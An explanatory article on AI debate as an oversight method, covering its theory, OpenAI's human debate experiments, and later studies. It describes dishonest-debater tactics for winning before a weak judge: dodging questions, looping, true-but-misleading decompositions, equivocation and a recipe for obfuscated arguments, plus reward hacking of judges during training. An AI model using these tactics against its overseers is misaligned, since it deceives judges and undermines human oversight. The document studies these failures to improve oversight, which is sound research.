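# Does AI debate reward entangling an opponent over showing the truth?

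## How is AI debate meant to favour the truth?

AI debate is a method of oversight in which two AI systems argue about a question before a less expert judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, whose verdict sets each system's reward. Researchers want such a method because the common ways of training AI rely on someone who can tell good answers from bad ones. A person can do that for a simulated robot attempting a backflip, but not for a proof of several thousand pages in a branch of mathematics they never studied. Debate adds a rival expert with a reason to find fault, in the hope that it will narrow errors down until they are small enough for the judge to see.

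### The game and its central bet

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while working at OpenAI. In the simplest version, two agents see a question and each states an answer. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". The agents learn by self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other many times and the training algorithm reinforces whatever play won. Self-play had by then produced superhuman Go programs.

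The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both were honest, but thought this would make things worse, because nobody has a definition of honesty to apply in advance and two agents with a shared interest could settle on lies that were consistent with each other.

The case for debate then depends on one claim by Irving and colleagues: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that at a Nash equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy) both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This hypothesis is about optimal play, but no practical system plays optimally, so what matters in practice is whether play near the optimum is also honest. They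 hope it is, but call this "far from a solid argument". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published some months later, also identifies the claim about refuting lies as the central assumption, and raises the question of whether it holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check.

The experimental support in 2018 was small. It used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the six pixels that the programs took turns revealing. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. With debate, the honest program won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start. When the liar could win with any wrong digit the judge chose, the honest program won only 74.4%, so a good part of the benefit came from making the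 liar commit to one digit. The game also favours honesty more than real arguments do, because the programs cannot falsify pixels, and six pixels leave no room for a long chain of reasoning with a mistake somewhere inside it.

### Narrowing a dispute until the judge can check it

Debate is meant to let a judge settle a question that is beyond them. The debaters narrow the dispute recursively, first to one sub-claim and then to a part of that sub-claim, until the judge can check what remains. Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes over an astronomically large range, but the steps are the same with small numbers.

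Suppose a debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. There are 8 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19). The rules require the debater to split the count into halves. To keep the total at 9, it claims 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The second figure is correct, but there are only 4 primes up to 10, so the opponent disputes the first. The debater must split again, and claims 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10. The opponent disputes the 2, which is the false figure. A lay judge now has five numbers to check. Only 7 is prime, since 6, 8 and 10 are even and 9 is three times three. The claim of 2 is therefore false, and so is the claim of 9 that depended on it.

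When a debater splits a false total into subtotals for each half of the numbers, either at least one subtotal is false or the two don't add up to the total, which a judge can detect by adding them. A debater who started with the true total can give true subtotals in every round. Each round halves the range in dispute, so about twenty rounds narrow a disagreement over a million numbers to a single number.

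But the opponent must dispute the right half. If it had disputed the figure for 11 to 20, the judge would have found 4 primes there, as the debater said, and the false total of 9 would have stood. A capable opponent can find the wrong figure by counting the primes in each half. In physics or economics, it may have no comparable way to find the error, which leaves room for obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments that reach a false conclusion through a flaw neither debater can locate.

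### What the complexity theory promises

Irving and colleagues support the proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. If the judge has to work out answers alone, it can solve problems in the class called P. If an AI supplies an answer with supporting evidence and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle problems in the class NP. For example, filling in a sudoku may take hours, but checking the finished grid takes a minute.

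Debate adds an opponent's reply. Write *q* for the question, *x* for the opening argument, *y* for the reply and *H* for the judge, with *H* = 1 when the judge accepts. The opening debater wins under perfect play exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some opening argument exists that the judge will accept whatever the opponent replies. Every further round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the question, the game covers PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on turns belongs to this class. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

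So a weak judge can in principle get correct answers to questions far beyond its own ability. But the theorem needs two strong assumptions, which Irving and colleagues state in their conclusion: the limited judge never makes a mistake, and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The second matters more here, because a debater with unlimited computing power finds every flaw that exists, however tangled the argument. This assumption rules out the failure that worries people about real debates. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the earlier theory left open whether the dishonest side gains an advantage once computation is bounded. The assumption of an error-free judge is also a strong one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) reports that learning through debate is brittle when the verifier's feedback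 contains noise, and that accuracy may then suffer disproportionately.

### Refutation and entanglement

A debater can win by refuting its opponent, which means showing the judge that a specific claim the opponent made is false or does not follow. It can also win by entanglement, which here means leaving the opponent unable to answer within the limits of the debate, even though the debater has not shown that anything the opponent said is false.

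Two debaters might disagree about whether an old bridge can carry a 12-tonne lorry. One says it can because each of its four girders holds 4 tonnes. The other quotes the maker's plate, which rates each girder at 2 tonnes. Four girders at that rating hold only 8 tonnes, so the judge can follow the refutation and reject the claim without knowing any engineering.

Suppose the first debater instead argues that the deck spreads the load, and gives fifteen estimates of stiffness, damping and speed which together imply that the bridge will hold. Each estimate looks reasonable alone. The opponent knows of similar bridges that failed under less weight and is sure the conclusion is wrong, but it cannot work out before its last turn which estimate is off. It says that they cannot all be right. The first debater asks which one is wrong, and the debate ends there. The judge is left with one detailed case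 and an objection that doesn't identify a specific error in it.

Critics can overwhelm an opponent with objections, just as liars can with elaborate theories. A debater with a correct answer may face eight objections and have room to reply to only three, leaving five unanswered. Irving and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a rule that a debater need only expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, whereas competitive debating between humans penalises anyone who leaves an argument unanswered. They also doubted that judges would find the rule natural. A judge who has seen one argument refuted may still believe another that is emotionally convincing.

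In both bridge debates, the winner gets the same reward. A debater that expects to lose has an extra reason to make the debate confusing, because only winning counts and the margin doesn't matter. Go players who are behind similarly start large fights, which worsen their expected score but raise their chance of winning. Irving and colleagues expected the same in debate, and noted that lying or misleading might be one way to raise the variance.

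### Why silence looks like an admission

The proposal relies on the debaters' behaviour to guide a judge who does not know the subject well enough to tell whether an unanswered argument is correct. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue over whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. If one player describes the colour of a pixel and the other declines to reveal it, Irving and colleagues treat the refusal as an admission that the description is true. This inference is sound in the game because the second player can see the pixel's colour and could expose a false description at once by revealing it.

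The same inference later became a working rule for verbal arguments. In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues explain that if one debater makes an argument and the other cannot show a flaw in it, their framework assumes the argument is correct.

How much a judge should infer from an opponent's silence depends on how often the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. In an invented example, the judge starts at even odds that an argument is sound, and the opponent never objects to sound arguments. By Bayes' rule, if the opponent exposes 95 in 100 flawed arguments, its silence should raise the judge's confidence to about 95%. If it exposes only 20 in 100, its silence should raise that confidence to only about 56%. An inexpert judge has little way of telling how reliably the opponent finds flaws. A skilled dishonest debater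 will also choose arguments whose flaws are hard to find, so the opponent is likely to miss flaws most often when the judge most needs them exposed.

Irving and colleagues wanted debaters of roughly equal ability, since a much stronger liar might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Self-play makes this easy by using the same model on both sides. But equal ability protects the honest debater only if finding a flaw is no harder than hiding one, which is already debate's central assumption.

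### Training, use, and what to measure

In many later experiments, a proposer offers a single answer and a critic comments on it or argues that it is wrong. To test whether the critic helps, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI or human expert argues to the judge with no opponent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is ordinarily in the same position as the judge in consultancy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the consultant defended the correct answer only half the time, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) concedes that a consultant with a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer is probably a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses "open" consultancy, in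 which the model defends its own answer. If debate beats either kind of consultancy, that shows that having an opponent helps the judge on average, but not whether the opponent refuted the wrong answers or only made them look bad.

Irving and colleagues meant debate as a training method. After training, the agent can answer the question without a debate. Elasky and colleagues instead study debates between finished models, which nobody trains on the outcome. The theoretical scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses debate both during and after training. Once trained, the two models still run the protocol, without human feedback, and the user trusts the first model's output unless the second points out a flaw, so silence counts as endorsement there too. If entanglement wins a single debate between finished models, the result is one bad verdict, but if it wins during training, the verdict is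 a reward and the algorithm will make the model use entanglement more.

This is why judge accuracy and proposer accuracy need to be measured separately. Judge accuracy is how often the judge's verdict is right. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is right, and after training that answer is what the user gets. For example, early in training the proposer might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly. If the judge accepts 40 of those answers and rejects 40 of the 50 wrong ones, it gives 80 correct verdicts. Later the proposer answers 80 correctly, but the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 40 of them, while rejecting all 20 wrong answers. Proposer accuracy has risen from 50% to 80%, but judge accuracy has fallen from 80% to 60%.

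That can happen because the proposer learns from the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. In the example, a right answer wins half the time and a wrong one never does, so right answers earn more reward on average. Elasky and colleagues make a similar argument that accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, because accepting a wrong answer reinforces flawed reasoning, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This seems right as long as correct answers earn clearly more than incorrect ones. If a critic learned to discredit right and wrong answers equally well, the proposer would have no reason to prefer the truth.

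In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a proposer and a critic against a weaker AI judge. They report the accuracy of both the proposer's final answers and the judge's verdicts. They score the answers against a reference that the training algorithm has no access to. For the verdicts they use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance, and which gives no credit to a judge that rejects everything. They count a fall in this coefficient during training as reward hacking, because it means the players are exploiting the judge's systematic errors.

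## What happened when human experts defended wrong answers?

Researchers can test debate without any AI by having people play all the parts. Barnes, Christiano, Ouyang and Irving did this at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. In the debates they describe, two people who understood a physics problem argued about it before a judge who did not. One defended the correct answer honestly, while the other defended a clearly worse answer and could use any trick the rules allowed. If a dishonest person could win under some set of rules, an AI system trained under them could probably learn to win that way too.

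### Physics puzzles before a lay judge

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts. It stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, the air weighs almost nothing, and the ice melts into the amount of water it was pushing aside. The debaters understood such puzzles thoroughly, but the judges still found them very confusing.

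The team looked for questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single decisive argument would settle. A question about a slinky caused trouble because videos showed what the spring does, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. Several others turned out to be underspecified when someone tried to build the dishonest case and found a reasonable argument for a second answer. Because the team wanted the easiest questions on which debate should work but didn't, debate's failures on them show how it can go wrong, but not how often it would on an ordinary question.

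In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and to compare their accuracy with two baselines. One was how often judges chose correctly before reading anything. The other, which is harder to beat, was how often they chose correctly after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed. The team then brought in very capable, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task, but the debates still did not work reliably.

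The team concluded that debate is only trustworthy if honesty has a large and systematic advantage, so a statistical edge over a baseline was the wrong goal. They instead aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. They then repeatedly ran debates, identified the trick that let a wrong answer win, and wrote a rule against it.

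### Dodging the question

In the free-text debates, the dishonest debater often kept the dispute from narrowing by not answering questions. They ignored them, pretended to misunderstand them, or called them too vague. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying density" meant and then asked a new question, which left the honest debater with no claim to refute. Barnes and colleagues explain that the dishonest debater did not want to answer, and was playing for time and trying to take control of the debate.

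The dishonest debater could also steer the debate away from the weak parts of their case. Judges struggled to track which objections a debater had answered, so a debater lost little by ignoring an objection and rewording their most compelling point. Many debates consisted largely of such restatements.

Barnes told Filan (2021), in an interview for the podcast AXRP, that a more careful judge would not have solved the problem. Suppose two physicists argue about a subject the listener doesn't understand at all, and each claims that the other has made a mistake. However closely the listener follows the argument, they cannot tell which alleged mistake to look into. But the physicists know which mistake is real, so the team looked for rules that would use the debaters' knowledge to choose what the judge examines.

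The researchers' main response was to replace free-text debate with a recursive structure. Each round starts from a claim and an objection to it. Both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four short claims, within 250 characters, and then write objections to each other's arguments, again within 250 characters. Each debater must concede or contest every objection they receive, and conceded objections become part of their argument. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so debaters must be ready to stake the whole debate on any objection they contest. The rounds stop at a fixed depth, or earlier if nobody contests anything. The judge then decides mainly on the last round, which should concern a very narrow point, and no longer has to remember which debater dodged which points.

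The judge still has to interpret concessions, and the team was not satisfied with its rule, which told judges to assume that a conceded objection would more likely than not have succeeded. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dishonest debater has a 10% chance of winning and raises a bad objection that would succeed 12% of the time if contested. The honest debater has an 88% chance of winning if they contest it. If they would have an 89% chance by conceding, they should concede, even though the objection is bad. Raising it has then increased the dishonest debater's chance from 10% to 11%. Barnes and colleagues describe the same incentive. They say they don't know the right rule, because what a judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, and that depends on what debaters expect the judge to infer.

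### Paying to choose the next dispute

When debaters contest several objections, someone has to choose which one the next round will examine. The 2019 rules left this open, and the team cautiously let the dishonest debater choose. A later version picked one of the two debaters at random to choose. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater could exploit that by returning to the same question whenever they were picked. The debate might then go on indefinitely without reaching anything the judge could understand. Barnes and Christiano call this looping, and it can produce a draw without refuting anything. Barnes told Filan that the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins, because a method that mostly ends in draws is useless.

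Under the rule against looping, a debater must give up a small part of their score to choose the next dispute. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will do this. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses, and if both will, one of them is picked at random to choose.

Suppose a debater gets 10 points for winning and loses 1 point each time they choose a claim to examine. An honest debater who knows where the error is might reach it in three choices, win, and finish with 7 points. A dishonest debater who uses three choices to examine an opponent's sound claims finds no error, loses the debate, and ends up 3 points worse off than if they had examined none. Under this rule, a debater also loses a point each time they repeat a question.

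The reward favours honesty only if the honest debater knows which part of the argument contains the error. If the argument is too large for either debater to check, the honest debater has to guess where the error is and loses some reward for guessing.

### True claims that lead to a wrong answer

A dishonest debater can also win without saying anything false, by dividing the problem up in a misleading way. In an invented example about a plain ice cube, with no bubble in it, the debater argues that water expands when it freezes, so ice shrinks when it melts. This cube's 1,000 cubic centimetres of ice will become only 900 cubic centimetres of water. The debater concludes that the water level will fall.

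The claims about expansion and shrinkage are true, and the figures are right for ice with nine tenths the density of water. But the argument uses the cube's total volume, when only the part below the surface pushes water aside. That part measures 900 cubic centimetres, the same as the meltwater, so the water level doesn't change when the ice melts. If the rules require the honest debater to choose one of the opponent's claims to dispute, there is no false claim to choose.

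Barnes and colleagues often saw dishonest arguments of this form. They found that debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater had made a compelling case and the honest debater could only attack it, and better when the honest debater was building an explanation. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, warned them that policy debate, a competitive format in American schools and universities, has known imbalances between constructing a case and attacking one. The team therefore made the rules symmetrical. Both debaters write at the same time, and each must present a case and can attack the other's.

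Symmetry guarantees the honest debater room to explain, but doesn't give them a way to attack a misleading conclusion. The 2019 rules already allowed objections to the overall structure of an argument. Barnes and Christiano describe a more explicit version, which they call meta-debate. Every argument comes with an extra question about which answer is better, given the claims made in that round, and the honest debater can choose to dispute that question next. In the ice cube example, they would accept all the claims about expansion and shrinkage and dispute only the step from those claims to the conclusion that the water level falls. The next round would be about whether the total volume matters or only the volume below the surface, and the judge could compare 900 with 900.

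The team also stopped asking judges whether a claim was true, because some claims are hard to call either true or false. The standard example is "the king of France is bald", since France has no king. Under the revised rules, the debaters give competing answers to a question and the judge decides which is better.

### One phrase with two meanings

Recursion helped make debaters commit to specific claims, but it also made it easier for a dishonest debater to use the same phrase in different senses at different points in the argument. A judge who reads mainly the last round sees a small piece of the argument without its context, and 250 characters leave little room to define terms.

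Counting primes gives a simple example of this. Suppose a debater claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, because there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 primes "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are 2 primes in that range, 5 and 7, but the debater has counted 5 twice and the total is wrong. If "between" excludes 5, the debater hasn't counted anything twice, but 7 is the only prime in the range, so the figure of 2 is wrong. The debater can defend either part of the argument by choosing the meaning that makes that part correct.

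One physics debate was about an iceberg that contained a large air bubble and floated in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume it takes up below the waterline) increases, so the water spills over. This argument is ambiguous about whether "the iceberg" includes the air.

Suppose the ice weighs 900 grams and has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres, and the bubble adds another 500 cubic centimetres, all below the waterline. The iceberg has to displace 900 cubic centimetres of water to float, and it does so with 500 of air and 400 of ice. When the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice has to displace all 900 by itself, so it sinks until 900 of its 1,000 cubic centimetres are under water. The water level stays the same because the iceberg still displaces 900 cubic centimetres.

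| What "displacement" counts | Before the air escapes | After | "The displacement increases" | "So the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice only | 400 cm³ | 900 cm³ | True | Does not follow |
| Ice and air | 900 cm³ | 900 cm³ | False | Would follow from an increase, in a full tub |

If the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, the dishonest debater says "displacement" meant the room the ice takes up under water, which does increase. If the honest debater accepts the increase but denies that the water spills over, the dishonest debater says it meant the volume of everything below the waterline, and an increase in that would make a full tub overflow. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but the dishonest debater only has to defend the part under attack. Philosophers call a similar move the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim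 and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

The honest debater can notice that the opponent is using a phrase differently than in an earlier round and still fail to show this to the judge within the character limit. Barnes and colleagues report that explaining the change sometimes worked, but not reliably, and they expected worse results with concepts less familiar than volume. The judge can't simply rule against vague statements, because an honest debater with 250 characters will make them too.

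When a phrase has only two meanings, the honest debater can ask which one the opponent intends, but "the displacement due to the iceberg" had more than two. It could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the larger volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, and it could include displaced air as well as water. If the debate is too short to rule out all the meanings but one, the dishonest debater can still choose among those that remain.

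### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes told Filan that she first thought of making debaters list in advance every claim they might use. This was hopeless because an opponent can ask about too many things for anyone to list. She discussed the problem with Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss, and Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that doesn't know what happened later.

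The team called this cross-examination. Under the rules, a copy of a debater is saved each time they write something, and the opponent can ask that copy what the statement meant. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters. Copies can't communicate with one another. The opponent may ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes from it.

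Unlike a person, a language model can easily be copied and saved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that one can run several copies of the model or, with less computation, delete the later messages from its input.

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the dishonest debater whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air below the waterline or only to the ice. The honest debater asks this before deciding which part of the argument to attack. The copy comes from the moment when the dishonest debater wrote the argument, so it doesn't know which part it will need to defend, and the answer that protects one part exposes the other.

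If the copy usually answers that the phrase means only the ice, the honest debater accepts that the displacement increases but disputes the conclusion that the water spills over. More ice below the surface raises the water level only if the total volume below the surface increases. Here the ice has replaced the air that escaped, so the total is still 900 cubic centimetres.

If the copy usually answers that the phrase means the ice and the air together, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower. On this meaning, the air is part of the iceberg, and it escaped rather than sank. The displacement of ice and air together also stayed at 900 cubic centimetres.

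The copy may also refuse to answer, or say that neither meaning is right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to address the complaint and, if the copy keeps evading, quote its answers to the judge. Barnes and colleagues only hope this will work. They reason that a debater needs specific claims to make a case, and that someone who would not commit to a claim under questioning should not be able to rely on it afterwards. They still thought some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the rule.

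A dishonest debater might try to avoid committing to an answer by giving different ones at random. But then the honest debater can question several copies of the dishonest debater and show the judge two answers that contradict each other.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination also extends debate's theoretical reach from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the class of problems for which a correct "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Such a problem is like a sudoku whose rules fit on a page but whose grid has too many squares for anyone to write down. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger. Evan Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* lists the same two classes for debate without and with cross-examination.

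The team explained the gain with the example of a computer that runs for 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps and whose memory holds more than the whole debate transcript. When *n* is 50, the run takes more than a quadrillion steps. A dishonest debater lies about how the run ended and describes the memory at the start, midpoint and end. If the debaters could write out the full contents of the memory, they could keep halving the disputed part of the run and reach a single wrong step after 50 rounds.

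But the memory is too large to write out, so the dishonest debater describes the midpoint only vaguely. This does little harm in the first round. The start of the run leads to one midpoint and the false ending needs a different one, so the two differ in at least one place in memory. The honest debater asks what is stored there and attacks the half that the answer makes false. After another round or two, however, the descriptions of both ends of the disputed stretch are vague too. The first half may then be correct on many readings of the midpoint and the second half on many others, even if no reading makes both correct. This is the iceberg trick on an enormous scale, and no feasible number of questions will settle which half is wrong.

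With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate what any place in memory held at any step. The copy doesn't know which part of the run is in dispute, so its answers amount to a complete but unwritten record of it, fixed in advance. The honest debater steers the debate to a step in this record that breaks the computer's rules. A single step involves only a few places in memory, which the judge can read. If the dishonest debater gives the same values as the copy, the judge sees that the step is wrong. Otherwise, the honest debater quotes the copy to show the judge the contradiction.

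In the proof, the honest debater must search a record of exponential length. Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that the NEXP result, like the one for PSPACE, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The honest debater must also be able to predict how the copies will answer. The team argued that this would hold if both debaters were copies of one model, and Barnes told Filan that the two would also share activations, the model's internal calculations. So the theorem shows that questioning a copy has a real advantage, but not that any debater that could exist would solve problems in NEXP.

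In later theory, "cross-examination" means something closer to Barnes's original idea of writing everything down. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to a single step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a circuit with *s* logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. This saves the judge time, but it assumes that one debater can write out the whole computation and that the other can find the mistake in it.

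Training a debater against copies of itself might also be unstable. A dishonest debater does best if all its copies tell the same story and its opponent can't predict that story, but the opponent is another copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose unless they make the same move, but they have no secret way to agree on one. Barnes and colleagues thought the game has no equilibrium and that training on it might produce strange behaviour.

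### How much the human debates show

Neither the 2019 write-up nor the December 2020 follow-up reports how many debates the team ran or how often judges chose correctly under any set of rules, and neither reports that the team reached its 90% target. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, which she described as fiddling around with people who pretended to be models. The evidence that the dishonest tactics work is still fairly good, because a few wins against able and patient judges are enough to show that a tactic can succeed. The evidence for the remedies is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but their detailed case for it consists of reasoning about examples such as the iceberg.

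The work was also mostly internal, with one small group inventing the rules, debating under them and deciding whether they had worked. The team knew that this was a weakness. In August 2020, Barnes sought outside debaters in *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*. The recruits had to be good at physics, argument and deception, and to believe that a dishonest strategy should win. They would face trained honest debaters, before judges from Mechanical Turk who had 5 minutes to assess the last round. Barnes planned only a small pilot, and expected it to expose problems in the experimental set-up before it provided much evidence about debate.

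Finding suitable judges remained difficult. Barnes and Christiano report that workers on Positly, another recruitment service, judged poorly, which they attribute partly to inattention and weak critical reasoning. They introduced a test and accepted only people who answered all five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. This gave them attentive judges with limited knowledge of physics, but any success would apply to this selected group and not to people in general.

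Cross-examination was the hardest rule to test, because a person can't forget the debate they just had. One substitute was backtracking. If a debater's answer about an earlier statement surprised the opponent, the two went back to that statement, settled its meaning and replayed the debate from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing debater could keep claiming to be surprised and stop the debate from finishing.

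The other substitute would use teams of two. When a debater was questioned about a disputed statement, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement would answer the same question. The challenger's teammate would then read both answers and guess which came from the person who had not seen the rest. If the guess was right, the challenger's team would win the debate. Barnes and colleagues had not yet tried this when they described it. A reader pointed out in the comments that a blind guess is right half the time, so any debater with less than an even chance of winning would benefit from issuing a challenge. Human debaters could show whether it helps to hold an opponent to one meaning, but not what an AI system would do after long training against copies of itself.

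## Why can an honest debater know an argument is wrong and not find the flaw?

The rules of 2019 and 2020 dealt with debaters who dodged questions, went in circles, or used one phrase in several senses. None of those rules solves what Barnes and Christiano call the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can write a long argument whose claims are all clear and nearly all true, and neither debater can find the false one. Barnes and Christiano said in 2020 that they had no fix for it.

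Several years before Barnes and Christiano's work, Irving and others had pointed out that playing a debate well might take more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano added that people arguing in ordinary language could often create debates with this problem, and that these debates were hard to tell from honest ones. If so, dishonest debaters may have a fairly general method for defending wrong answers.

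### Knowing that an argument fails without knowing where

The opponent in the bridge debate was sure the conclusion was wrong but couldn't tell which of the fifteen estimates was off. If one estimate is wrong and the opponent has time to recheck only three, there is an 80% chance that all three are right.

Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know has a wrong conclusion, though neither knows which steps are flawed. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that a search is unlikely to find one. The honest debater can truthfully say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that at least one must be.

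A judge can't just accept that reply, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a correct argument. If a long argument depends on every step, nobody can rule out an error by checking a few of them. Whether the argument is correct or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it can be trusted, and another who says it probably contains an error. Checking a step will rarely distinguish the two cases, because almost every step in the obfuscated argument is also right.

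Another condition is that the honest debater can't convince the judge that a critic would have found an error if there were one. That claim may be false, or the honest debater may not know whether it's true. They may also know it's true from long experience with similar problems, but be unable to turn that experience into an argument the judge can follow.

Cross-examination helps little here because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either. An earlier copy of that debater can answer every question consistently without revealing the flaw.

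### One false claim among a thousand

Barnes and Christiano show how such an argument works with an example from formal logic. A dishonest debater has to defend a false statement F. They choose another statement, A, which neither debater can settle and which seems as likely to be true as false. It might be that the number of primes below 10<sup>40</sup> is even. They then claim:

(1) A

(2) A ⇒ F

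The arrow means "implies", so if both claims were true, F would be true. An implication is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. Since F is false, claim 2 is false if A is true, and claim 1 is false if A is false. Exactly one of the two claims is wrong, but the honest debater would have to work out whether A is true to know which.

The dishonest debater then defends each claim in the same way, using two more statements, B and C, that are also as likely to be true as false:

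(1.1) B ⇒ A

(1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

(2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claims 1.1 and 1.2 together imply A, and claims 2.1 and 2.2 together imply that A implies F. Again, exactly one of the four claims is false.

| Is A true? | What else matters | The only false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | C is true | 2.1 |
| Yes | C is false | 2.2 |
| No | B is true | 1.1 |
| No | B is false | 1.2 |

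If A, B and C are independent of one another, each of these cases has a probability of one in four.

The debater could have supported A with the simpler pair "B" and "B ⇒ A". But if A were true and B false, B would be an unnecessary false claim, giving the honest debater a second false claim to attack. "B ⇒ A" doesn't have this problem because it is true whenever A is true. However many times the debater splits the claims in this way, only one of the final claims is false.

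Each further round doubles the number of leaves, the claims at the bottom. After ten rounds, one of the 1,024 leaves is false, so checking one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and checking 100 different leaves has about a 10% chance. The dishonest debater has to write only 20 claims, two in each round, because a recursive debate follows only one branch. The honest debater could find the false leaf by settling one statement in each round, but the dishonest debater chose those statements because nobody in the debate could settle them.

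Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for doing this in ordinary language. The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to help prove the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats the procedure. They may eventually end up defending something true. If they don't, they have accumulated false assumptions that make it easy to argue for a false conclusion.

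The trick depends on the argument needing every one of its claims to be true. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) compares such an argument with one that rests on a majority. Suppose a debater says that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion, which stands if at least 50 do. If the conclusion is unsupported, at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support it, so one random check has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie. If the debater instead says that exactly 50 papers support the conclusion, one false report is enough to mislead the judge, and someone may have to check all 50 to find it.

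Li and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of checks. Suppose an argument splits each claim into two parts that must both be true, and does this for ten rounds, ending with 1,024 final claims, or leaves. A checker who wants to be right at least 95% of the time, whether or not the conclusion is true, needs at least 922 human judgements, however they choose what to check. The proof assumes that the checker can learn what a human would say about a leaf only by asking. A real expert often has other knowledge that makes some leaves look more doubtful than others, so the limit matters most when expertise gives no hint about where the error is.

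### A number that nobody can factor

In the logic example, it isn't clear how a judge would check a leaf. Barnes and Christiano's other mathematical example is more concrete. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the primes, but mathematicians can easily show that they exist, because tests can distinguish prime numbers from composite ones (products of smaller numbers) without finding any factors.

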